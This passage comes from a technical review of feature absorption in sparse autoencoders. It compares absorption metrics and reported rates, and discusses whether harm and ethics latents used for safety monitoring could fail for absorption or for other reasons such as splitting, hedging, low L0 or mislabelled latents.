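Both metrics also require a model that represents the concept well. In *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026) excluded Pythia-70M from their absorption results because this very small model has too few detectable first-letter features. They note that SAEBench issues a warning for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters.

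### How rates vary with sparsity and width

Chanin and colleagues found that absorption increased as SAEs got sparser or wider in the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents. The effect of sparsity fits the theory, in which the gain from absorption grows with the weight on the sparsity penalty. A wider SAE has room for more specific latents, each of which could absorb a broader feature. Absorption rates showed no clear pattern across layers but differed widely between letters.

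All the Gemma Scope SAEs use JumpReLU, so Chanin and colleagues also trained L1 SAEs on Qwen2 0.5B and both L1 and TopK SAEs on Llama 3.2 1B. Absorption occurred in these too, so it is not peculiar to Gemma. However, these SAEs cover only early layers of two small models, which is too little evidence to establish a trend.

Karvonen and colleagues tested more than 200 SAEs of seven types, with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. Absorption worsened with width in every type, although only slightly in Matryoshka SAEs, a hierarchical design. The same trend held in Gemma Scope SAEs with up to a million latents for the 2- and 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 models. Reconstruction and automated interpretability scores generally improved with width, so in practice too, choosing SAEs by these scores favours those with more absorption.

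The most detailed figures come from Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who applied the strict projection test to 36 SAEs for a Gemma model. They examined five of them closely:

| SAE | L0 | Tokens absorbed | Precision of main latent | F1 of main latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 4,000 latents | 40 | 4% | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 40 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| TopK, 65,000 latents | 160 | 3% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
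| TopK, 65,000 latents | 640 | 0% | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| L1, 65,000 latents | 187 | 12% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

At an L0 of 40, the wider TopK SAE absorbed ten times as many tokens as the narrower one. Raising the wider SAE's L0 to 160 nearly eliminated these missed cases but added false alarms. The main latent's precision fell from 0.80 to 0.42, so on average, more than half of the tokens it fired on did not start with the right letter. At an L0 of 640, absorption was gone, but the main latent was useless as a detector because it fired on at least half of the tokens starting with each of about nine letters.

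The absorption figures in the table pool the tokens of all letters. Weighting each letter equally lowers the rates to between 22 and 32 per cent for the widest TopK SAEs at an L0 of 20 to 40, and to at most 2.4 per cent for any TopK SAE with an L0 of 160 or more.

By the same letter-by-letter average, no L1 SAE had an absorption rate above 7.8 per cent, but this does not make the L1 SAEs better detectors. In those with an L0 below about 50, the main latents fired on only 9 to 70 per cent of a letter's tokens, and no other latent carried the letter's direction on the rest. These SAEs had low absorption because they had no proper latent for the letter. An absorption rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the main latents' recall.

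Gupte and colleagues provide figures for the later layers, which the ablation metric cannot reach. They were studying what happens to SAEs when someone prunes a model, that is, removes some of its weights, and they ran SAEBench on the unpruned models as a baseline. They report both the average projection score and the rate of full absorption:

| Model | Layers | Projection score | Full absorption |
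|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0–8 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9–17 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 18–25 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | all tested | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Mistral 7B | three layers | 0.43 | 0.42 |

In Gemma 2 2B, absorption was highest in the last third of the model, which supports Chanin and colleagues' belief that absorption continues beyond layer 17. The Mistral rates are several times higher than the Gemma rates, but they come from only three layers and from SAEs made by a different developer. Differences in how the SAEs were trained may explain the gap better than differences between the models.

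### What the silent latent computes

According to the theory of absorption, the encoder subtracts the specific feature from the general latent's score until that score falls to zero. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at the general latent's score on tokens where a specific latent fired and the general one did not. In an L1 SAE, a latent fails to fire only when its score is zero or less, but in a TopK SAE it can also fail to fire because too many other latents have higher scores.

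This second explanation accounts for most of the cases in which the general latent fails to fire in the TopK SAEs. With *k* set to 20, the latent's score was still positive on 85 to 96 per cent of the tokens, compared with 2 to 12 per cent for a randomly chosen latent, so the score still contained some evidence of the letter. However, a slightly larger *k* would not have made the latent fire. In SAEs with a *k* of 80 or more, its median rank was between 500 and 2,900.

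The researchers also found that the encoder rows of general and specific latents are nearly perpendicular. In the proof with one parent and one fully absorbed child, the cosine between the two rows is about −0.71. But a letter has many children, and if the general latent subtracts *n* of them equally, the cosine with each is −1/√(1 + *n*), which is −0.1 for 99 children. Nearly perpendicular rows are therefore compatible with absorption, and a search for pairs of latents with opposed encoders would miss many cases.

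### Concepts other than spelling

Jakub Dvořák (2026) ran both metrics on properties for which nobody had compared them before, in *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?* He first reproduced the effect of sparsity on first letters, using Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Absorption fell from 0.127 at an L0 of 22 to 0.010 at an L0 of 445. The curve for a token's last letter had the same shape, with similar or higher rates.

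He then measured absorption for whether a token is capitalised, and the metrics disagreed. A version of the projection metric that requires one dominant absorbing latent gave a rate of 0.12 on 130 tokens. Replacing the concept's direction with a random one gave 0.03, so chance overlap would account for about a quarter of the measured rate. With the ablation metric, he found no absorption in any of the 727 candidate tokens for Gemma 2 2B or the 273 for Gemma 2 9B. The capitalisation figures are not comparable with the first-letter rates above because they come from pools of candidate tokens. The same version of the projection metric gave 0.53 on spelling.

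Dvořák checked whether the zeros had a trivial cause. The 9B model answered the capitalisation question correctly 91 per cent of the time, so it could do the task. At the same layer and L0, the ablation metric gave an absorption rate of 0.045 for spelling, so it could detect absorption. He also made the spelling task harder until the model's accuracy fell to about 90 per cent, and the metric still detected absorption in roughly 2 to 3 per cent of cases.

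Dvořák concludes that the projection metric over-reports absorption for capitalisation relative to the ablation metric. He suggests that the SAE spreads this very common property across several latents, so a single dominant projection is partly an accident of geometry. The ablation metric requires one latent with a clear lead, so it would also return zero if several latents had absorbed capitalisation together. Its zeros are therefore good evidence that no single latent takes over the way latent 1085 does for "short", but weaker evidence that a general capitalisation latent would have no gaps.

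The audit has other limits, most of which Dvořák states himself. It has a single author and covers one family of models and one type of SAE. Capitalisation is the only property outside spelling with enough data. The others, such as common suffixes, had 9 to 33 tokens each. The effects are small, and he does not show a case where trusting the projection metric led to a practical error.

In one set of results, as the model's accuracy on first letters rose from 53 to 97 per cent, the absorption rate measured by ablation rose from 0.011 to 0.030, while the projection rate stayed at about 0.60. A low ablation rate can therefore mean that the model is bad at the task. A model that answers questions about harm inconsistently could get a low rate for that reason alone.

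In *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) measured absorption for families of related concepts in GPT-2 as part of a test of their own SAE design. Neither this paper nor the audit measured absorption for harm.

### Searching without a probe or labels

Finding absorption without labelled examples would avoid the difficulty of defining harm. *looking for feature absorption automatically* describes an attempt to do this on Gemma 2 2B. The researchers expected an absorbed pair of latents to have similar effects on later layers, since both write the parent's direction, but never to fire on the same token. They ablated latents in one SAE, recorded how the latents of a later SAE changed, and looked for pairs that met both conditions.

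The method did not work. Some of the pairs it returned had no apparent connection, and others did fire together once someone wrote a suitable prompt. Pairs of single-word latents were also a problem, because latents for "Barack" and "Obama" would have similar effects and never fire on the same token, even though neither absorbs the other. The similarity scores did not separate into two groups, and plausible cases of absorption appeared at both ends of the range.

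Removing only the probe is easier. Zhang, Lin and colleagues counted a token as absorbed whenever a specific latent for its letter fired and no main latent did. They called a latent specific if at least half of the tokens that activated it belonged to that letter. Across their TopK SAEs, this count correlated with the probe-based rate at 0.975, and at 0.993 when they also chose the main latents without the probe. The count still requires the correct letter for every token. For harm, the equivalent would be a large set of texts reliably labelled for both harm in general and its specific kinds.

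## Whether harm and ethics concepts meet the conditions for absorption

As of December 2026, no study appears to have published an absorption rate for a harm or ethics concept. Researchers still test new SAE designs mainly on spelling. *Tree SAE* (2026), for example, uses the first-letter task. Zhang and colleagues use fruit as their example of a concept family, with apple, banana and pear as the children.

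The evidence on harm is therefore indirect. According to the theory, a harm latent can lose cases to absorption if four conditions hold:

1. The model represents harm in general as a direction.
2. The SAE has a latent for that direction.
3. The same SAE has latents for specific kinds of harm.
4. A text that contains a specific kind of harm nearly always contains harm in general.

There is some evidence for the first three. The last is the most doubtful, because moral concepts have many exceptions.

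### A general harm direction in the model

The closest evidence comes from *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (Yu, Yi and colleagues, 2026), which uses moral foundations theory. The theory divides moral concerns into Care, Fairness, Loyalty, Authority and Sanctity. Care is the closest to harm because it covers suffering and cruelty.

For each foundation, they collected about 200 one-sentence scenarios in which someone violates it. They also collected scenarios in which someone only breaks a social convention. The direction for Care is the average activation on the Care scenarios minus the average on the convention scenarios. They computed these directions in 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They then checked whether Reddit posts people had labelled with a foundation scored higher along its direction than posts in a comparison group.

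In the seven base models, which had not yet been trained as assistants, all 35 combinations of model and foundation showed modest separation. The AUC is the chance that a random post from the labelled group scores above a random post from the comparison group, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. It was above 0.55 in every case, and the best model averaged 0.66 across the five foundations. These figures come from whichever layer separated the groups best. A direction this weak could not serve as the probe in an absorption test, although a classifier trained for the purpose might do better. Assistant training made Care easier to separate in Llama 3.1 8B and harder in Qwen2.5 7B, so whether these concepts meet the conditions for absorption may differ between models.

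Yu and colleagues take the separate directions as evidence that morality has several dimensions, against the theory that all moral judgement comes down to perceived harm. If they are right, a model may have a direction for harm but none for moral wrong in general, and a broad ethics latent would have no single feature to track. Their results don't settle this, because five directions can be distinguishable and still share a large component, just as "poisoning" and "arson" can both contain "harm". Loyalty and Authority are also barely distinguishable, lying at most 0.27 standard deviations apart in every model.

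### General latents beside specific ones

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, found latents with both general and specific labels in one SAE. They studied a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers so that training can favour the better ones. Their SAE had 16,384 latents, of which 64 were active at a time. They looked for latents that fired differently on preferred and rejected answers, had GPT-4o rate each candidate's relevance to safety, and kept 32. These are some of the latents they describe:

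| Latent | Label | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1472 | harmful, explicit or discriminatory content | general |
| 11702 | harmful or unsafe content | general |
| 12174 | cybercrime and hacking | specific |
| 8102 | disrespectful language | specific |
| 5351 | data privacy and protection | specific |

The general labels may be misleading. In its human description, latent 11702 fires in contexts about avoiding violence and showing respect. Instructions for hacking need not contain a warning, so a latent for warnings about harm would not be a parent of hacking, and it would be correct for it not to fire on instructions without one.

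Yu and colleagues examined every fourth layer in the four of their models that had SAEs, and picked the ten latents whose decoder columns lay closest to each foundation's direction. GPT-5.1 labelled the latents from their top-activating web texts, and five human reviewers checked the labels and corrected about 8 per cent. At layer 27 of Qwen2.5 7B, one latent responds to "harms and risk factors to health or systems". Others in the same SAE respond to injuries, natural disasters, large-scale catastrophes and grim statistics about suffering. This looks like a parent latent with several children, but the labels are based only on top examples, so they can't be used to judge recall.

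Yu and colleagues report that Care splits into latents for physical suffering and for emotional distress in the assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B. The first is well supported by a latent that fires on graphic descriptions of suffering, such as rabbits eaten alive by maggots. But their table lists the latent they cite for emotional distress as an Authority latent for organisational management. The table also lists other Care latents, including ones for atrocities, pollution and online child abuse. They found no latent in any of the four models that they could confidently assign to Loyalty, which they attribute to the small sample of web texts.

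They also tested whether these latents affect behaviour. They added up the decoder columns of a foundation's ten latents, steered the model with the sum, and measured how far its answers to a moral questionnaire shifted. In 17 of 20 cases, the effect matched or exceeded that of steering with the foundation's own direction. In the Llama assistant model, the strongest settings also lowered its score on a general knowledge test by about 3.4 percentage points.

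Absorption would help explain this result, because an absorbing latent's decoder column includes part of the parent's direction. But the researchers chose the ten latents for their closeness to that direction, so the sum would probably point roughly the same way even without absorption. Steering also adds a latent's decoder column whether or not the latent would have fired by itself. The experiment therefore can't show that any general latent failed to fire when it should have.

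### A catalogue of narrow safety latents

The largest collection of specific latents comes from Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*. They trained TopK SAEs on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, and catalogued 1,758 latents related to pornography, politics, violence and terror. They built the catalogue as follows:

1. They assembled 10,000 pairs of texts. One text in each pair contains a concept, and a language model rewrote it to remove the concept and change as little else as possible. For example, an insult became a polite complaint.
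2. They kept a latent for a concept if it had a precision above 0.75 and a recall above 0.2 on these pairs.
3. A language model wrote a description of each remaining latent from texts that activated it.
4. Another model used the description to predict which segments of a text would activate the latent. Predicting whole segments instead of single tokens cut the cost by about 55 per cent, and the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.8 with the token-level ones.

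Many of the latents are very narrow. The pornography group alone has 309 latents, including ones for slang terms for sex workers, the web addresses of adult sites, and the number codes that Chinese adult sites use to get past filters. Other latents respond to human trafficking or profanity. Some latents are broad, such as one at layer 26 that responds to sexual content in several languages.

The number of safety latents depended heavily on sparsity. Weng and colleagues compared SAEs of the same width, with 20,480 latents each, trained on the output of one component of layer 17:

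| Active latents per token (*k*) | Safety latents found |
|---|---|
| 20 | 366 |
| 200 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0 |

They explain that at high *k*, only a few latents pass the filter, and these capture a concept in general terms. An SAE with *k* = 200 thus has many more latents that could absorb a general one than an SAE with *k* = 1,000. The spelling experiments also showed less absorption at a high L0. However, the sparsest SAE had fewer safety latents than the one with *k* = 200, so the number of possible absorbers does not always rise with sparsity.

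Weng and colleagues deliberately set a low recall threshold because they expected a typical safety latent to represent one sub-concept of a broad theme and so miss most of the theme. This makes sense for building a catalogue, but it could hide absorption. If a general violence latent had lost 70 per cent of its cases to narrower latents, it would pass the filter with a recall of 0.3 and look like another narrow latent. If it had lost 85 per cent, the filter would discard it.

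### Why having both kinds of latent is not enough

Absorption requires a specific latent that can fire in place of the general one, but finding such a latent doesn't prove absorption. If an SAE has both a harm latent and a poisoning latent, both may fire on the same text, each adding its own direction to the reconstruction. Their labels and top examples could look the same as they would under absorption.

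A pair of latents from different layers is not evidence of absorption, because each layer has its own SAE. For example, the layer 17 latent for Chinese number codes cannot absorb cases from the broad sexual-content latent at layer 26.

In one experiment, Weng and colleagues asked the model 50 times for the main function of each of 20 pornographic websites, and recorded the activations of three latents associated with adult content. For onlyfans.com, the model was highly confident that the site was for adults, but all three latents were almost inactive. Weng and colleagues suggest that the model relied on other latents they had not observed, or that it only weakly associates the site with explicit content.

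Absorption could explain the OnlyFans case if a more specific latent, such as one for OnlyFans or subscription platforms, fired and added the adult-content direction to the reconstruction while the general adult-content latent did not fire. Confirming this would require finding the specific latent in the same SAE and repeating the test that Chanin and colleagues ran for the word "short". Without that evidence, the cause of the missed detection is unknown.

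### When a kind of harm occurs without harm

The standard examples of absorption have no exceptions. *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) uses India and Asia: every text about India is about a place in Asia. Harm is less tidy, and the answer depends on which general concept the latent is supposed to track:

| Text | Specific concept | Is someone harmed? | Is it wrong? | Is the text dangerous? |
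|---|---|---|---|---|
| A player kills an opponent in a video game | killing | no | no | no |
| A surgeon opens a patient's chest | cutting a body | injured, but for their benefit | no | no |
| A historian describes a Victorian poisoning | poisoning | yes | yes | no |
| A court fairly fines a dangerous driver | punishment | yes, in a limited sense | no | no |
| A user asks how to poison a neighbour | poisoning | not yet | yes | yes |

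Poisoning nearly always implies harm as a topic. It implies wrongdoing less reliably, since some poisonings are accidents. It rarely implies that a text is dangerous, because most writing about poison is history, fiction, medicine or news. A plain poisoning latent is therefore more likely to absorb a latent for harmful topics than one for dangerous requests, which would be the most useful for a safety monitor.

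Researchers' datasets are inconsistent about such cases. Shi and colleagues' data include a request for tips on a backstab in the video game *Dark Souls*, and the preferred answer gives the tips. Weng and colleagues' data include a description of a shooting game called *Terror Attack*, which they label as extremist activity. Its harmless counterpart is the same game with "enemy forces" in place of terrorists. A latent that fired on both games would be wrong by Shi and colleagues' standard and partly right by Weng and colleagues' standard.

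Absorption depends on whether the model's own harm direction is present, regardless of whether a human would call the text harmful. In another of Shi and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to "poison the atmosphere" in a story, and the rejected answer refuses to help with poisoning living beings. The model that wrote it seems to have treated a figure of speech as a real threat. If a model's harm direction also responds to the word "poison" in harmless contexts, poisoning will imply harm more reliably inside the model than it does in the world. Researchers could measure this by checking how often a harm probe responds to harmless texts about poison.

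Exceptions should weaken absorption, as they did in the toy experiment. The simplified formula for that case was δ = λp₁₁ ÷ 2p₀₁, where p₁₁ is now the share of texts with both poisoning and harm, p₀₁ is the share with poisoning alone, and δ cannot exceed 1. With λ set to 0.1 for illustration, it gives:

| Share of poisoning texts that contain harm | δ | Harm latent's strength when both are present |
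|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 90% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The exact numbers depend on λ, but absorption falls quickly as exceptions become more common. On this account, a harm latent should barely activate on kinds of harm with almost no exceptions, and activate somewhat weakly on kinds with many.

An SAE whose penalty counts active latents should behave differently, because weakening the harm latent without silencing it does not reduce the penalty. In the same simplified model, full absorption reduces the penalty by λ on each text with both features and adds an error of 1 on each text with poisoning alone. It therefore lowers the loss only if p₁₁ ÷ p₀₁ exceeds 1 ÷ λ. With λ at 0.1, more than about 91 per cent of poisoning texts would have to contain harm. The harm latent would be silent on poisoning above that threshold and fire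 at full strength below it.

Killing in general does not reliably imply harm, but a wider SAE can split "killing" into one latent for video games and another for murder reports. A murder report almost always implies harm, so the murder latent could absorb harm even if a general killing latent could not. The same might happen with dangerous requests if an SAE learned a latent for requests to poison someone. This is an inference from feature splitting, and nobody appears to have tested it on harm.

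The SAE's training text also matters. Weng and colleagues trained on questions and answers about their four risk areas, and Shi and colleagues used safety data in the final stage of training. Violent words probably occur with real harm more often in such data than in ordinary web text, which is full of games, films and crime novels. If so, an SAE trained to find safety latents could be more prone to absorption than a general one.

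### Which harms are most exposed

A specific latent can absorb harm only if the SAE learns that latent, which depends largely on how common its concept is. Templeton and colleagues checked this for chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 names in each category. In each of their three SAEs, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent when its frequency per token was slightly below 1 divided by the number of latents that ever fired. That frequency was roughly one mention in a million tokens for the smallest SAE and one in 12 million for the largest, which had about 12 million latents in use.

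If kinds of harm follow the same rule, a poison mentioned once in five million tokens would probably have its own latent in the largest SAE but not in the smallest. The poison's latent could then absorb the harm direction in the largest SAE, whereas a harm latent in the smallest might still fire on texts about the poison. However, Templeton and colleagues counted single words, and many kinds of harm, such as coercion within a family, have no single word that marks them.

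The harms most likely to be absorbed are therefore common, easy to tell apart from other topics, and rare in harmless contexts. This is an inference from the theory and from experiments on other concepts. In the proof, the pressure towards absorption is also stronger for more common concepts. Child abuse and ransomware seem to fit better than killing, which is very common but often appears in fiction and games. Emotional manipulation is probably less likely to be absorbed, since it has no distinctive vocabulary and an SAE may not give it a clean latent.

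More kinds of harm should meet the conditions for absorption in wider SAEs, because wider SAEs learn rarer concepts and split loosely defined concepts into more specific ones. This is consistent with the spelling results, in which absorption increased with width. A broad harm latent in a wide SAE might fire on obscure harms but miss familiar ones, so a developer who tested it only on unusual cases would overestimate its recall.

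## Other reasons a harm latent misses cases, and how to tell them apart

Absorption is only one possible reason a harm latent fails to fire on a text about poisoning. In absorption, another latent fires on the text and adds the harm direction instead. Other causes involve no such replacement and may need different remedies. For example, adding latents tends to make absorption worse but reduce feature hedging, a problem in SAEs that are too narrow.

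Formal definitions can fail to separate absorption from other reasons a latent misses cases. Zhang and colleagues say absorption occurs when a parent concept's latent fails to activate on part of a child concept. By that definition, any time a harm latent misses a case of poisoning, the miss counts as absorption, regardless of which other latents activate.

### Feature splitting

When a broad latent splits completely, no general latent remains, whereas absorption leaves a general latent that fails to fire on some cases. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of punctuation, where an SAE may have separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general.

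*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) describes an idealised split in which the narrower latents divide the original latent's inputs among themselves and all write the same direction. An absorbing latent writes that direction and also one of its own.

A harm latent could split into one latent for harm in news reports and another for harm in fiction. Someone who found only the first and labelled it "harm" would measure low recall, but could fix this by using both latents. A *k*-sparse probe would reveal the split. In the spelling experiments of Chanin and colleagues, adding the second latent to the probe typically raised its F1 score by 0.05 to 0.1. Both splitting and absorption were more frequent at higher sparsity, so a low L0 does not distinguish them.

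Some of the narrower latents may respond to words instead of meanings. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions latents that fire on the word "bank" in any context. A narrow harm latent might similarly fire on "kill" in both a murder report and a computer manual.

### Feature hedging

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that an SAE with too few latents to give every feature its own mixes correlated features into one latent. The simplest SAE in the paper had one latent and two features to reconstruct, a parent and a child. The parent occurred in 25 per cent of inputs, and the child occurred only with the parent, in a fifth of those inputs. The latent learned mostly the parent, but its cosine similarity with the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity with the parent, in both the encoder and the decoder.

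A short calculation explains the quarter. Suppose the latent's encoder and decoder directions are both f₁ + cf₂, scaled to length 1, and there are no biases. If c is 0, the latent reconstructs the parent perfectly and always loses the child, so the average squared error is 0.05. The error is lowest, at 0.038, when c is about 0.24. The SAE reconstructs both features imperfectly because this gives a lower average error than losing one of them entirely.

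If harm is the parent and poisoning is the child, this latent would fire at about 1.20 on poisoning and 0.97 on other harm. Hedging between a parent and its child therefore makes the general latent fire more strongly on the child, while absorption makes it fire more weakly or not at all.

Hedging is more likely to cause misses when two features rarely occur together. In another experiment, the second feature occurred in 10 per cent of inputs with the first feature and 20 per cent of those without it, and the latent for the first feature acquired a negative component of the second. Since few recipes are harmful, a harm latent in a narrow SAE might acquire a negative component of cooking in the same way, and then fail to fire on a recipe that contains poison.

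To measure hedging in language models, the researchers added 64 latents to trained SAEs and kept training them. If the old latents had been hedging, their decoder columns should have lost some of what the new latents represent. The effect was much larger in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but even those with 65,536 showed some effect. In one case, the researchers added a single latent, which came to track links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that changed most along the new latent's direction tracked "rel", the HTML attribute used mainly for such links.

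If the missed kind of harm has its own clean latent, hedging is an unlikely explanation, because the SAE had room for both features. The weights also help tell hedging from absorption, because hedging changes the general latent's encoder and decoder in the same way, while absorption changes only the encoder.

### A sparsity level that is too strict

A low L0 can cause similar mixing even when the SAE has enough latents. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs on five features, with two present on average. One feature was positively correlated with the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. When they lowered the L0 to 1.8 and started from the correct solution, training moved away from it, and the latents for the other four features each took on some of the feature correlated with all of them.

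A larger experiment used 50 features with a true L0 of 11. At an L0 of 5, every latent was affected, whereas at 18 many were still correct. The SAE trained at an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the correct features and the same L0. Raising a low L0 to the correct value during training did not fully repair the latents.

No one knows the true L0 of a language model, so as indirect evidence the researchers measured the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder columns, which should rise when latents share components of the same features. In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Probes that used a few latents also worked best at an L0 near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100.

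That figure does not suit every concept. In the Gemma Scope SAEs, the cleanest first-letter latents appeared at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. They recommend their measure mainly for ruling out L0 values that are clearly too low.

If a harm latent improves in an SAE with a higher L0, that alone does not show that the original L0 was too low, because a higher L0 also reduces absorption. Damage across many latents is better evidence. If the L0 is too low, latents for unrelated concepts should be mixed too, and the harm latent's misses need not coincide with the firing of a more specific harm latent.

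### A latent narrower than its label

Sometimes a latent works properly and the label is wrong. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia labels "lasting, enduring, eternal states", but in its top examples the strongest activation is consistently on the word "forever". Someone who tested the latent on texts about permanence would find many misses, none of them due to absorption.

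Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, found that such errors were common among supposed reasoning latents. For each of 22 combinations of model, layer and data set, they picked the 100 latents that best separated reasoning from ordinary text. They took ordinary text and inserted a few of the words or phrases that most strongly activated each latent. This made 45 to 90 per cent of the latents significantly more active, depending on the combination, though these figures include latents with only small increases.

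They used a language model to test 248 of the remaining latents. The model wrote ordinary texts meant to activate each latent, and paraphrased reasoning texts, keeping their meaning, to stop the latent from activating. None of the latents passed. The test was very strict because the model had up to ten attempts to find counterexamples. The result shows that every tested latent had exploitable errors, but not how often those errors occur in normal text.

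Ma and colleagues offer an explanation that differs from absorption. They split the activation on a reasoning text into a fixed cue, such as the word "wait", and a part that varies with the wording. In their model, an L1 penalty largely preserves the cue but suppresses the varying part, because the latter is spread over many small components that each incur a cost. The share of the varying part that survives is at most:

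√(2/π) · exp(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√n / 2b

Here *n* is the number of dimensions in which the wording varies, *b* is the size of the varying part, and λ is the sparsity coefficient. If u is 1, the limit is 48 per cent. With four times as many dimensions, u is 2 and the limit falls to 5 per cent. The result doesn't require a parent and child feature, and it holds even if the decoder columns are perfect.

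A latent labeled "harm" may also detect only a word that is common in harmful texts, such as "bomb" or "kill". It could get that label because it separates one set of harmful texts from a set of harmless ones. It would then miss most texts about poisoning or coercion, even though no other latent had absorbed them.

### Moral latents that follow the word "morally"

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026) give the strongest warning about labels in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*. They studied 14 models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and 14 SAEs trained on seven of those models. They first searched each SAE for latents whose activation changed more between two versions of a moral phrase than between two versions of a neutral one, and found 37 to 222 per SAE.

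The moral prompts in this search all ended in "is morally", but most of the neutral ones ended in "is typically". When the researchers swapped the endings in one SAE for Llama 3.2 1B, its 91 supposedly moral latents followed the last word:

| Content of the prompt | Ending | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | "morally" | 0.150 |
| Moral | "typically" | 0.007 |
| Neutral | its usual ending | 0.001 |
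| Neutral | "morally" | 0.096 |

For the main test, the researchers wrote new pairs of phrases that differed in only a few words, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Five annotators who did not know the intended categories rated 242 pairs, and the researchers kept the 227 that met their criteria for agreement. Of these, 80 were moral, 107 concerned another standard (prudence, etiquette, taste or evidence), and 40 were purely descriptive. Each phrase appeared once before "is morally" and once before "is".

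When a sentence ended in "morally", the latents fired on descriptive phrases, such as one about a harvest after steady rain, at 0.70 to 0.99 of their level on moral ones, depending on the SAE. Without the word, their activation on moral phrases fell to between 1 and 33 per cent of its previous level. Replacing "morally" with "ethically" preserved about four fifths of the original response, "socially" about half and "logically" about a third. Opening the sentence with "Morally speaking" had hardly any effect, so the latents depended on the word at the position where the researchers measured activation.

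A harm latent found through a similar contrast could have low recall simply because most harmful texts lack its cue word. However, Liga and colleagues read the latents only at the last token of each prompt. They would have missed a latent that fired on "mocking" but not on the last token, so the study does not establish that SAEs lack latents for moral content. The researchers also found better latents when they compared moral phrases with phrases about other standards, all ending in "is morally". In 11 SAEs, these latents fired on descriptive phrases at only 0.09 to 0.40 of their level on moral phrases.

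### Harm that the SAE never reconstructs

An SAE can also lose information about harm altogether. The residual, sometimes called dark matter, is the part of an activation that the reconstruction leaves out. If the harm direction is in the residual, no latent has reconstructed it, so there is no absorbing latent to find.

Liga and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two versions of a phrase survived reconstruction. Let *d* be the difference between the model's activations for "comforting" and "mocking", and d̂ the difference between the SAE's two reconstructions. Their capture measure is:

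R² = 1 − ‖d − d̂‖² / ‖d‖²

An R² of 1 means the SAE reproduces the difference exactly. If both reconstructions are identical, d̂ is zero and so is R². R² is negative when d̂ is farther from *d* than zero is. For example, if *d* has length 1 and d̂ has length 0.5 at right angles to it, R² is 1 − 1.25, or −0.25.

With "morally" at the end, the average was below zero in 13 of the 14 SAEs and 0.38 in the other. Without the word, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.49. An SAE can have values this low and still reconstruct each prompt fairly well. In the SAEs that the researchers examined closely, using their earlier prompts, the moral difference between two versions made up 4 to 11 per cent of the squared size of the activation, less than the 16 to 29 per cent made up by the reconstruction error.

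Some of the information an SAE loses may still be easy to read. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a residual can contain structure predictable from the same activation the SAE received. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared Gemma Scope with SAEs trained only on clinical text. On clinical material, Gemma Scope left more linear structure in the residual, which more specialised latents could have captured. An SAE trained on ordinary web text might lose details of rare harms for the same reason.

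A probe can help distinguish absorption from information loss. If the probe detects harm in the model's activation but not in the SAE's reconstruction, the SAE lost the information. Under complete absorption, the probe should still detect harm in the reconstruction because another latent supplies the harm direction.

### A model with no single harm concept

The model may also have no general harm feature for a latent to track. It might represent cruelty, fraud and danger separately, or have only a much broader feature for anything bad. If it represents them separately, a cruelty latent that doesn't activate on fraud is correct.

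Liga and colleagues found evidence of broad evaluation in all 14 models. They copied the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between positions, from the run on the better version of a phrase into the run on the worse one, then measured how far the model's verdict moved. The ten heads they had previously identified as moral accounted for about the same share of the total effect on moral phrases as on phrases about other standards. The ratio of the two shares was 1.00 with "morally" in the prompt and 0.90 without it.

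They also computed a direction from pairs about prudence, etiquette, taste and evidence. Adding it to the activations raised the models' verdicts on moral and descriptive phrases too. A latent for this direction could look like a harm latent in a set of violent texts, but also fire on rudeness or a failed harvest.

The models still distinguished morality from other standards. When asked which standard a phrase involved, they chose the same one as the annotators for 81 to 92 per cent of prompts. In seven of the eight smaller models tested, removing or swapping the direction for moral words weakened moral verdicts by 2 to 11 per cent, and other verdicts less or not at all. A model could therefore have both a shared mechanism for judgement and a separate moral direction. The study leaves open whether there is a direction for harm in particular, because its moral pairs mix harm with fairness,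 honesty, consent, property and loyalty.

One test is to train a probe on some kinds of harm and try it on others. If a probe trained on violence and poisoning fails on fraud, that suggests the model has no shared direction for harm, at least at that layer. The probe could also fail because it learned the vocabulary of its training texts, so the harmless examples need to contain similar words.

### An audit for one latent

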